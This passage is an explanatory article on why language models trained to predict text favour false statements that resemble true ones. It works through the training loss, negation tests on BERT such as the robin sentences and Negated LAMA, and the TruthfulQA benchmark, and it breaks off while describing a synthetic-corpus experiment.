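# Why language models trained to predict text give high probability to false statements that resemble true ones, with negation as the test case

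## What is language-model training, and what is the claim about it?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "The food was", it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability is fairly high for "delicious", "expensive" or "bland" and close to zero for most other words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers first train these models on very large collections of text, without marking the sentences as true or false. At that stage, a model improves only by predicting the text better.

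Since 2019, researchers have asked whether models trained to predict text give high probability to false sentences that resemble true ones. They usually test this with negated sentences. "Birds cannot fly", for example, differs only by "not" from "Birds can fly", which people have good reason to write. A model that has learned which words usually go together might give the false sentence a higher probability because it resembles the true one.

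### Predicting text

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the processing for readers outside the field. The model has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state (a long list of numbers) for every token in the text. A token's state can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The model makes its prediction from the final layer's state for the last token.

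Most current models learn by the next-token objective. The training program takes a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities at each point with the token that came next, and adjusts the model so that it would have given that token a slightly higher probability. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, describe an ideal model, which no real model matches. It gives each next word exactly the probability that the word has in the corpus, the body of text that the model learns from. If "bird" followed "A robin is a" six times out of ten there, the ideal model would give "bird" a probability of 0.6. Saunshi and colleagues call this the "true" distribution, but "true" here means only that the probabilities match the corpus, even if the corpus is full of mistakes about robins.

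The probability that a model gives to a piece of text is the text's likelihood. For a whole sentence it is a product, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out in its definitions. Treating each word as one token:

P("Birds can fly") = P("Birds") × P("can", given "Birds") × P("fly", given "Birds can")

A sentence's likelihood is the probability that it appears in text, which is easy to confuse with the probability that it is true. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives an example. People breathe all the time and die once, yet "a person dying" is more likely to appear in writing than "a person breathing", because breathing is too obvious to mention.

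BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, was trained with a different objective, called the masked-word objective. The training program hides some of the words in a text, and the model has to fill them in from the words on both sides. The first tests of negation used BERT and its contemporaries, so their results come largely from models trained differently from today's chatbots. Both objectives, however, reward the model for giving probability to the word the writer used.

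### Base models and post-training

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer, or with another question if the text looks like the start of an exam paper.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In Laubrock's account, it begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Further stages use human or AI preferences. One common method, direct preference optimization, trains the model to favor the better of two candidate answers. According to one influential view, post-training adds little knowledge and mostly teaches format and style. Even if that is right, post-training can change the model's answers. Several of the base models that Laubrock tested judged negated statements differently from their post-trained versions.

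The argument about resemblance concerns what a model learns from prediction alone, so testing a base model gives direct evidence about it. An assistant has also had further training, so if it handles "not" correctly, it may have learned to do so at either stage.

### Similar contexts and opposite meanings

The distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, is older than language models of this kind. Textbooks credit it to the American linguist Zellig Harris and the British linguist J. R. Firth, who famously wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Harris gave the example of "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which occur in almost the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. From this overlap alone, one could infer that "oculist" is closer in meaning to "eye-doctor" than to "lawyer".

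In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) went back to the original writings of Harris and Firth and found that the two disagreed about a good deal. Harris took a word's context to be the other words around it, while Firth also included the situation in which people speak, such as the objects and people present. A model that learns from text alone has only Harris's kind of context. Harris also recognized that shared context does not guarantee shared meaning. His example was a spoken remark about bumping into a pole, which could mean hitting a post or meeting a Polish person by chance.

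Distributional similarity is the extent to which two words or sentences occur in the same contexts. It is very useful for prediction. If "oculist" appears only a few times in the training data, a model can use patterns learned from the many sentences about eye doctors, and most of those patterns will also apply to "oculist".

This borrowing can go wrong with antonyms. "The water is hot" and "the water is cold" have the same frame, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out, so methods that place words by their contexts put "hot" and "cold" close together. But at most one of the two sentences is true of the same water at the same time. Antonyms also often appear in the same sentence. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, counted word pairs in 17.7 million sentences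 of contemporary American English. They found that 97% of adjective pairs with opposite meanings shared sentences significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 76% of synonym pairs. The pairing is also quite specific, with "hot" paired with "cold" rather than "chill".

A model's internal states can contain information about which words are opposites, even when a similarity score does not show it. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) compared synonyms and antonyms inside three base models and found that the usual similarity score barely separated the two groups. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal states as its input, to name the relation between two words. It recognized antonyms with up to 98% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, and up to 68% in the smallest. However, the word pairs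 appeared in neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected", and the experiment did not test whether the models use the contrast when they predict text.

### Why negation makes a clean test

Antonyms are poorly suited to testing whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. "Hot" and "cold" differ in frequency and in their other associations, and "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" are both false if the water is lukewarm. Negation avoids most of these problems. A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated, and in simple sentences about a single thing, changing the polarity makes a true statement false and a false statement true.

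Researchers usually test this with minimal pairs. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) defines these as nearly identical sentences that differ in one targeted way, such as "Mary is sad" and the ungrammatical "Mary are sad". The method controls for sentence length and how common the words are, both of which affect likelihood. In a minimal pair for negation, the sentences differ only in whether they contain "not".

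In the standard example, "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree" are true, while "A robin is a tree" and "A robin is not a bird" are false. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, adapted the example from a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues on human brain responses, and made 72 sentences on this pattern from 18 nouns and nine categories.

The set works because "robin" and "bird" are as closely related in the negated sentences as in the affirmative ones. If a model's probabilities reflect only which words go together, "bird" should be more probable than "tree" with or without "not". If they reflect truth, "tree" should be more probable when "not" is present. One weakness is that people rarely have a reason to write "A robin is not a tree", so the true negated sentence is unnatural. To test the effect of naturalness, Ettinger added 16 sentences from a later study. Some are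 things people might well say, such as that quitting is not very easy for most smokers, and others are deliberately less natural, such as that vitamins and proteins are not very bad.

Both the robin test and the birds test use cloze prompts, which are sentences with a gap where researchers read off the model's probabilities. The format comes from psychology, where the cloze probability of a word is the share of people who choose it to fill the gap. Kassner and Schütze (2019) used pairs such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. Negated prompts are harder to score, because so many words would make "A robin is not a ___" true that there is no single correct filler. Ettinger therefore scored the model's top answer only on the affirmative sentences, and on the negated ones checked which of two given words received more probability.

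### Four things to measure

Studies of negation report several different quantities, and it is easy to take one for another.

| Quantity | How researchers obtain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a word in a gap | Read the model's probabilities at the gap | "bird" against "tree" in "A robin is not a ___" |
| Probability of a whole sentence | Multiply the probabilities of all its tokens | "A robin is not a bird" against "A robin is not a tree" |
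| Answer to a question | Pose the question and record the reply | "Which of these is not a bird: a robin or an oak?" |
| True-or-false verdict | Present the statement and ask for a judgment | "A robin is not a bird. True or false?" |

Comparing the probability of a whole sentence with that of its negation can mislead. Suppose that "not" follows "A robin is" once in fifty times. The probability of every sentence that begins "A robin is not" then includes a factor of one fiftieth, whether it ends in "bird" or "tree". If "A robin is not a bird" is less likely than "A robin is a bird", that may therefore show only that "not" is rare. It is fairer to compare "A robin is not a bird" with "A robin is not a tree". They share their first five words, so the probability of those words cancels, and the comparison depends only on how likely "bird" and "tree" are to come next.

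A model that is asked a question has to process an instruction as well as a sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking questions with measuring probabilities directly on six models. In one task, they measured the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", and also asked the models which word was more likely to come next. The direct measurements generally did as well as the questions or better, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. So a wrong answer to a question is weak evidence that the model's probabilities are wrong.

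In newer models, asking a question can work better than measuring sentence probabilities. Pasternak tested 17 post-trained models on where the stress falls in a sentence. An English speaker answering "Who did Phil give a book to?" stresses the recipient, "senator", and not "book". Sentence probabilities beat chance in every model and beat questions in the small models, but the best result, 95.3%, came from asking a large model which of two sentences was better. Pasternak's explanation is that these models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted, which makes the probabilities less reliable as a measure, whereas a question can include a sentence that the model would never write. Pasternak suggests also testing this idea on plainly false statements. If it holds there, a model's answer about whether "A robin is not a bird" is true could be more reliable than the probability it gives the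 sentence. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found higher scores from questions than from direct probabilities in nearly all its comparisons, on inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all".

The choice of test also depends on the kind of model. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that a sentence-completion test could be unfair to post-trained models, which are later trained to respond to requests. Recent work on such models often uses questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports the answer change rate, the share of correctly answered questions whose answer changes when the question is negated. This rate doesn't directly measure how likely the model is to write a false sentence.

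### The claim

Kassner and Schütze gave an early version of the claim in 2019. They suggested that BERT's training objective encourages it to fill a gap by analogy with similar sentences in its training text, so it will usually fill the gap wrongly when the sentence most similar to a negated one is affirmative. Kassner later said in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don’t Know What Stuff Isn’t* that a model that has learned that a bird can fly should also treat "a bird cannot fly" as false, a standard BERT had failed to meet.

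The general claim applies to both training objectives and is not limited to negation. Training a model to predict text leads it to give higher probability to statements that resemble common text, whether or not they are true. Closely resembling a common true statement therefore raises the probability of a false one, as "Birds can fly" does for "Birds cannot fly".

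## Why would predicting text favour falsehoods that resemble truths?

Training adjusts the model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The formula for the loss does not refer to truth. The argument that training favours certain falsehoods rests on this formula and an assumption about what models do in contexts that rarely appeared in training.

### The loss and its minimum

The usual formula is the cross-entropy loss, which Saunshi and colleagues define as an average over the corpus. The loss at each point in the text is −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

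A context such as "The capital of France is" may occur many times, with different words after it. Let p(w) be the share of those times that the word w came next, and q(w) the probability that the model gives to w. The average loss for that context is

L = −Σ p(w) log q(w) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where each sum runs over the vocabulary. The sum that contains only p depends on the corpus alone, so training cannot change it. The sum that also contains q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus's. It is never negative. Since log x is at most x − 1, the sum of p(w) log [q(w) / p(w)] is at most Σ q(w) − Σ p(w), which is at most zero, and the divergence is the same sum with its sign reversed. It equals zero only if q(w) = p(w) for every word. The loss is therefore smallest for the ideal model introduced earlier,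 whose next-word probabilities are the corpus's own.

Truth can affect this result only through the corpus. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, imagines repeatedly adding "The capital of France is Berlin" to the training text. If "Berlin" then follows "The capital of France is" 60% of the time and "Paris" 40%, a model that copies those shares has a loss of 0.67 in that context. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 and "Berlin" 0.01 has a loss of 2.77, so further training would push it toward "Berlin".

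The result covers only contexts that occur in the corpus. Two models with the same loss can make quite different predictions for other contexts, because the loss has no term for them. Real models also fall short of the minimum loss. In the networks that Saunshi and colleagues analyze, the internal state behind each prediction usually has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has words, so the model generally cannot match the corpus exactly. Contexts that produce nearly the same state get nearly the same predictions, even if writers continue them differently.

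### From "Birds can" to "Birds cannot"

The argument about negation has four steps:

1. Training moves the model's probabilities toward those of the corpus.
2. Many contexts are rare in the corpus or missing from it, and there the model has to generalize from similar contexts.
3. The context most similar to a negated statement is usually the same statement without the negation.
4. The word that belongs after the affirmative therefore gains probability after the negated version, where it makes the sentence false.

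An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that "Birds cannot" occurs only a few times in the corpus, and that "fly" has a share of 0.05 there. "Birds can" is common, and "fly" follows it with a share of 0.6. If the model predicts the word after "Birds cannot" by averaging the two, with a weight of 0.2 on the direct evidence and 0.8 on the evidence from "Birds can", then

P("fly", given "Birds cannot") = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.49

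That is almost ten times what the direct evidence supports. The word "talk" has a share of 0.3 after "Birds cannot" and 0.01 after "Birds can", so the same average gives it 0.068. "Talk" is six times as likely as "fly" on the direct evidence alone, but the model makes "fly" seven times as likely as "talk". "Talk" would become the more likely word only if the direct evidence had a weight of more than about 0.7. A real network has no explicit weights of this kind. The average stands in for what happens when two contexts produce similar internal states.

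Training corrects such an error only weakly because the error adds little to the average loss. If a model gives "fly" a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.05 after "Birds cannot", the loss in that context rises by about 0.48 on average, counting all other words as a single alternative. If "Birds can" is a thousand times as common, the average loss over the two contexts rises by less than 0.0005.

Lopez-Paz hypothesizes more generally that models quickly learn a simple pattern that fits most of the training examples and memorize the exceptions. The standard example is an image classifier trained on photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand. It can reach zero training error by using the background color and memorizing the few cows on beaches. It then labels new photographs of cows on beaches as camels. By analogy, a language model would learn that "birds" goes with "fly"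 and memorize negated sentences as exceptions.

A low loss can also hide a failure to react to a single symbol. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved this for copying strings of 0s and 1s in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Their proof covers a wide class of Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. If such a model can confidently copy every opening stretch of some endless string, then for each long enough stretch there is another string that it copies wrongly at almost the same loss. They also tested Google's Gemma 3 4B on a string of 0s and a string of 0s ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the model's predictions for the two converged, and the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. A single 1 among 0s is a little like a single "not" in a sentence, but the proof depends on long inputs and "Birds cannot fly" has only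 three words, so it doesn't show that models ignore negation.

The most doubtful assumption is that the affirmative is the most similar context. Similarity here means closeness in the model's internal states, and training can change those. "Birds cannot" may be rare, but "cannot" and "not" are common, and a model that ignored them would predict badly in many other sentences. It could therefore learn to treat "Birds cannot" as more like "Pigs cannot" than like "Birds can". That alone wouldn't prevent the error, because people write "Pigs cannot fly", and generalising from that sentence would also produce "Birds cannot fly". To get the answer right, the model has to combine what it has learned about birds with what it has learned about "cannot".

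### Repeated falsehoods and new ones

The false sentences discussed so far rarely appear in the corpus, but others appear often, and a model can learn to repeat them. If most people who write about breaking a mirror mention seven years of bad luck, a model minimises its loss by giving those words high probability. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer with high likelihood on the training text an imitative falsehood.

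A perfect predictor would produce imitative falsehoods, but it would give "fly" a probability of only 0.05 after "Birds cannot", because that is how often the word follows in the example above. The model's probability of 0.49 is an error of generalization. It predicts the text badly and also leads to a false sentence.

Discussions of the risk often combine these separate claims. One example is *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a catalog of 21 risks by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021). They start by noting that a sentence can be likely without being correct. Web text contains misinformation, as well as novels and jokes that nobody meant as fact, which a model may draw on in the wrong setting. The truth of "Obama is president" depends on when someone says it, and they argue that the training text does not capture this. They also give the birds example, and cite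 Kassner and Schütze's experiments as evidence that models confuse the two sentences.

Weidinger and colleagues add that training only on true statements would not solve the problem. In their example, a model trained on sentences such as "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", which may well be false. A perfect predictor of those two sentences would give "cat" no probability after "Leila owns a", but it would be useless because it could only repeat its training text. Models produce new sentences by recombining familiar ones, and some of the new sentences will be false.

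The two claims also lead to different expectations about what would help:

| | Imitative falsehoods | Errors of generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | Birds cannot fly |
| Would a perfect predictor make them? | Yes | No |
| Larger model | As many or more, because it matches the corpus better | Fewer |
| More text of the same kind | No improvement if the falsehood stays as common | Fewer, where the new text covers rare contexts |
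| Only true training text | Removes the source | Some remain |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that larger models will not fully solve the problem. Their conclusion follows directly from the loss for imitative falsehoods, but for errors of generalization it holds only in the weaker sense that some contexts will always be rare. They also argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may do more harm than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the more accurate model.

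### How TruthfulQA has fared

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to test for imitative falsehoods. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and each is one that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. They first tested questions on the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

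The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% of a sample of 250 truthfully. Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, for example, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Researchers call this inverse scaling, and the theory of imitative falsehoods predicts it. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

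The scoring helped the small models somewhat, since it counted "No comment" and irrelevant true statements as truthful, and larger models gave more informative answers. The selection of questions also worked against GPT-3. But GPT-Neo/J, which Lin and colleagues had not used to select questions, showed the same trend, and larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these questions, so the form of the questions was probably not the cause.

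*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) contrasts repeating superstitions with making arithmetic mistakes. GPT-3 gets a multiplication wrong because it has failed to learn the pattern in its training text, so a larger model should do better. But when it repeats a superstition, it has probably learned the pattern well. The paper argues that larger models would still repeat superstitions, but it calls this argument speculative, and that caution was justified.

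*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* updated the benchmark in January 2025. By then, the most capable models often scored highest, and the best one tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Larger base models also seemed to score higher, so post-training cannot explain the whole reversal. It seems to explain part of it, because base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability. According to the update, it was less clear how base models would do when they write their own answers with no examples to follow.

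This is evidence against the prediction about size, but not against the mathematics of the loss. A perfect predictor repeats the most likely answer in its context, which for a question about mirrors need not be the superstition. Larger models may be better at recognizing contexts in which writers give the correct answer, which is one reason some researchers think that learning to predict text can favour true statements.

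High scores on TruthfulQA can have other causes too:

- **Guessing from the options.** In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. The authors responded with a version that has one right and one wrong answer per question. Models scored similarly on both versions, which suggests that they had not relied much on the trick.
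- **Exposure to the test.** One check in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) flagged Google's gemma-7b as having probably seen TruthfulQA during training.
- **Faulty answers.** *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date.

The new version has a weakness involving negation. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, or 62.5% when the count of negations was left out. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about misconceptions, where the right answer is often "No", but it means a model could gain points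 just by preferring negated answers. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, which left 476 of 790. The ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same, so the shortcut probably doesn't account for most of the differences between them.

Other recent experiments also complicate the expectations about size and data. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the OLMo3 base models saved at different points in training. Each prompt labeled some obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then presented a claim that sounds false but is true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or one that sounds true but is false. The labeled examples fit two rules equally well, "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true".

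During training, the models switched back and forth between the two rules, even though their loss and their scores on standard tests looked stable. Larger models generalized better across the tests as a whole, but they still switched. Wen and colleagues suggest that deeper and shallower ways of predicting compete for a model's limited capacity. If so, more training text would not steadily reduce errors of generalization. But their test measures how a model uses the examples in its prompt, not how often it would write a falsehood unprompted.

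*When Context Misleads* (2026) found another form of inverse scaling by testing Qwen3 base models with prompts whose examples set a misleading rule. Larger models were generally better at learning from examples, but overall they were worse at resisting misleading ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best among the leading models tested, but it followed the facts only 55% of the time. As with imitative falsehoods, the model errs by continuing a false pattern, though here the pattern comes from the prompt rather than the corpus.

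### Likelihood and truth

Lopez-Paz, a researcher at Meta, says that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. A lie that people repeat a million times becomes likely but stays false, and unlikely things happen every day, such as someone winning the lottery or learning that they have a rare disease. A model trained only to maximise likelihood will tend to give a higher probability to a generic continuation than to an improbable truth.

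The argument against sufficiency is the stronger of the two. A model that gives a low probability to one particular person winning the lottery is making a good forecast, even if that person then wins. The forecast is a problem only when the model has evidence about the case, such as a report of the winner's name, and still predicts what people usually write. Weidinger and colleagues describe a similar problem from earlier tests, in which GPT-3 often answered with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one, such as the Namibian town of Keetmanshoop.

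Lopez-Paz also shows that the loss can get worse while accuracy improves. On a question with two possible answers, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 has a loss of 0.67. If it gives the right answer 0.49, it gets the question wrong with a loss of 0.71, and if it gives only 0.01, the loss is 4.6. A model that gets ten questions wrong at 0.49 therefore has an average loss of 0.71, while a model that gets seven right at 0.51 and three wrong at 0.01 averages 1.85. Choosing the model with the lower loss would mean choosing the one that gets every question wrong.

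Veličković and colleagues showed that, if a model is equally confident in all its answers, a rise in its confidence must come with a large enough rise in accuracy, or its loss will be higher than that of a less accurate model. In their experiments on a simple task, choosing the model with the lowest loss led to the wrong choice mainly when the test data differed from the training data. Lower loss is a better guide to accuracy when the two are similar.

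Lopez-Paz proposes judging a statement by whether it holds up across many different settings. People trust that Paris is the capital of France because newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias all agree, and they would distrust a claim that one large source made and every other source contradicted. He argues that a model would still need this principle however much data it had, because the world keeps producing new settings. This argument is plausible for new events but weaker for statements about birds, because the facts about birds and the meaning of "not" hardly change.

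### Is a probability an assertion?

A natural objection to the whole argument is that calling the model untruthful confuses a forecast of what people write with a claim about the world. On this view, a model that gives "fly" a probability of 0.49 after "Birds cannot" is estimating how the text will continue, not asserting that birds cannot fly. It also gives some probability to "talk".

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) discusses the view that a base model's output may function only to be statistically probable, while suitable further training can give a model's output the function of being true. It then sets out the case against treating even chatbots as making assertions. Chatbots may not understand what they produce, may lack beliefs and intentions, and may not keep track of what their listeners think. They also seem to have nothing to lose when they are wrong. Other philosophers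 give the example of a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints but still doesn't assert anything about the temperature. Williams and Bayne take the middle position that some chatbots make "proto-assertions", an early form of assertion.

The objection that a model asserts nothing is stronger for imitative falsehoods, which can be accurate predictions of text, than for errors with negation. If people usually write that a broken mirror brings bad luck, a model that gives those words a high probability has predicted the text correctly, and the problem arises only when someone reads its output as an answer. With "Birds cannot fly", however, the model gives "fly" a probability of 0.49 when it follows "Birds cannot" only 5% of the time, which is a prediction error even if the model asserts nothing.

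Whether a chatbot's output counts as an assertion may not matter much to the people who use it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the term "quasi-assertion" for what chatbots do, and notes that their lack of beliefs and intentions does not by itself make this a different way of passing on knowledge. Evans and colleagues judge an AI system's truthfulness by whether its statements are true, so that nobody has to settle what it believes.

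How often the software writes a false statement of a given probability depends on how it chooses words. For example, a model might give "fly" a probability of 0.49 after "Birds cannot", with no other word more probable. If the software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, it will complete the sentence with "fly" about half the time. If it always takes the most probable word, it will do so every time.

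## What did the first tests with negated facts find?

The first tests appeared in 2019 and used models that were very small by today's standards. Researchers usually tested two versions of BERT, BERT-base with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and BERT-large with 340 million. The Llama model mentioned earlier has 8 billion, which is still small today. The 2019 results are dated, but most later work on the claim starts from them.

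### The robin sentences

*What BERT is not*, which Ettinger first posted in July 2019, includes 18 pairs of simple sentences, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is a tree", and the same 18 pairs with "not" added. Both BERT models gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in all 18 affirmative pairs and in none of the negated pairs.

Adding "not" barely changed BERT-large's own top predictions. Its first two choices after "A robin is a" were "bird" and "robin", and after "A robin is not a" they were the same two words in reverse order. Changing "a" to "an" had more effect. After "A hammer is a", the model ranked "hammer", "tool" and "weapon" highest, but after "A hammer is an" it ranked "object", "instrument" and "axe" highest. "An" rules out most of the vocabulary, so using it greatly improves a model's predictions, whereas "not" rules out very little. Ettinger similarly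 argues that predictive models use whichever cues are most reliable, and that negation often doesn't lead to a clear prediction.

The results for the added sentences were different. In the published version of February 2020, these sentences make up 64 items, because each of the 16 contexts appears with and without "not" and with two possible endings. The 72 simple sentences bring the total to 136. The table shows how often each model gave the true ending the higher probability.

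| Sentences | Comparisons | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, affirmative | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Simple, negated | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Natural, affirmative | 8 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Natural, negated | 8 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Less natural, affirmative | 8 | 75% | 75% |
| Less natural, negated | 8 | 0% | 0% |

The models did well on negated sentences that people might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". Ettinger suspects this is because such statements are probably common in the training text, not because they sound natural. If that is right, BERT may have learned the phrases without learning what "not" does. Its other predictions also suggest this. BERT-large's top four words after "quitting isn't very" included both "easy" and "difficult", and it predicted both that a fast food dinner on a first date is "romantic" and that it isn't. But each group had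 only eight comparisons, so a single sentence changes the score by 12.5 points, and Ettinger warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small sets.

### Negating tens of thousands of facts

Later that year, Kassner and Schütze (2019) reported a much larger test in *Negated LAMA*, the first version of their paper on the birds example. LAMA is a collection of cloze prompts that Fabio Petroni and colleagues had just built to find out which facts language models learn in training. Each prompt is a fact with its last piece missing, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ___". The facts come from records of births and deaths, the database Wikidata, a collection of commonsense statements called ConceptNet, and the reading-comprehension questions in SQuAD.

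Kassner and Schütze negated the prompts mostly by hand. Most facts share a template, so changing "X was born in Y" to "X was not born in Y" negates the sentences about thousands of people at once. ConceptNet's statements were harder to negate, so they kept only the 2,996 of 11,458 that were easy and negated those automatically with a small dictionary of negated verbs. The version they published in July 2020 has 42,867 negated sentences.

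Because negated prompts have no single right answer, they compared each model's predictions with and without "not", using two measures:

- **Rank correlation.** The model's probabilities put its vocabulary in order, from the likeliest word to the least likely. The correlation is 100 if the order is the same for both prompts and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
- **Overlap.** This is the percentage of prompts for which the top answer stays the same.

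The table gives both measures, with the correlation first, for the largest group of Wikidata facts and for two of the other sources.

| Model | Wikidata | ConceptNet | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 90.6 / 46.6 | 91.1 / 32.0 | 91.8 / 46.9 |
| ELMo | 96.2 / 78.6 | 96.8 / 63.5 | 97.1 / 62.0 |
| ELMo 5.5B | 96.3 / 89.4 | 96.2 / 53.5 | 96.4 / 53.1 |
| BERT-base | 87.4 / 52.1 | 89.9 / 34.9 | 89.5 / 42.9 |
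| BERT-large | 84.8 / 45.0 | 88.6 / 31.3 | 86.5 / 41.9 |

Transformer-XL is trained to predict the next token, as most current models are, so the high correlations are not limited to models trained to predict masked words. Adding "not" changed predictions least in ELMo, a 2018 model that combines a network that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, and most in BERT. BERT's results also varied a lot with the type of fact. For dates of birth, BERT-large had a correlation of only 56.8, and its top answer almost always changed.

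Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT had mostly not learned the meaning of negation. The overlap figures support a weaker conclusion. In all three columns of the table, BERT-large changed its top answer in more than half of cases, so "not" clearly had some effect, but neither measure shows whether it was the right one. A new answer may be as false as the old one, and an unchanged answer may be true. For example, BERT-large wrongly completed "Marvano was born in" with "Rome" (the listed answer is Belgium), so "Marvano was not born in Rome" would have been correct.

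Individual predictions are easier to judge. The paper lists some of BERT-large's answers with their log probabilities. The table also shows these as ordinary probabilities, assuming the logarithms are natural.

| Prompt | Top answer | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds can ___ | fly | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| Birds cannot ___ | fly | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| The theory of relativity was developed by ___ | Einstein | −0.3 | 0.74 |
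| The theory of relativity was not developed by ___ | Einstein | −0.6 | 0.55 |
| Havana is the capital of ___ | Cuba | −0.0 | above 0.95 |
| Havana is not the capital of ___ | Cuba | −0.0 | above 0.95 |
| The capital of Azerbaijan is ___ | Baku | −0.0 | above 0.95 |
| The capital of Azerbaijan is not ___ | included | −1.9 | 0.15 |

"Fly" was more probable after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can". Borrowing from "Birds can fly" cannot explain this by itself, because an average of the shares of "fly" after the two phrases cannot exceed the larger share. Text about penguins, ostriches and other flightless birds probably also made "fly" more likely. The best-known example in this literature may therefore partly reflect an accurate prediction of what people write. Havana is a clearer example of borrowing, because people rarely have a reason to write that it is not the capital of Cuba. BERT-large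 nevertheless gave "Cuba" a probability close to 1.

The models also handled a few patterns sensibly. They tended to complete "X died in" with a city, but "X did not die in" with "battle", "office" or "prison". Kassner and Schütze's explanation is that people rarely write that someone did not die in New York, while "he did not die in prison" sounds normal.

### A corpus with as many negations as affirmations

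One possible reason for the failures is that negated sentences are much rarer than affirmative ones in ordinary text. Kassner and Schütze tested this by training BERT-base from scratch on artificial text in which the two were equally common.

1. They made up 200 subjects and took 20 adjectives that form ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad".
2. They divided the subjects into groups and gave each group one adjective from every pair. If the members of a group are good, then "x is good" and "x is not bad" are both true of each member x.
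3. For 70% of the subjects, the training text contained all the true sentences, affirmative and negated. For the others it contained only one kind.
4. BERT learned from this text by the masked-word objective alone, for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training file).
5. They then tested it on the sentences they had left out. If the text had included "x is good" but no negated sentences about x, BERT had to complete "x is not ___" with a word like "bad".

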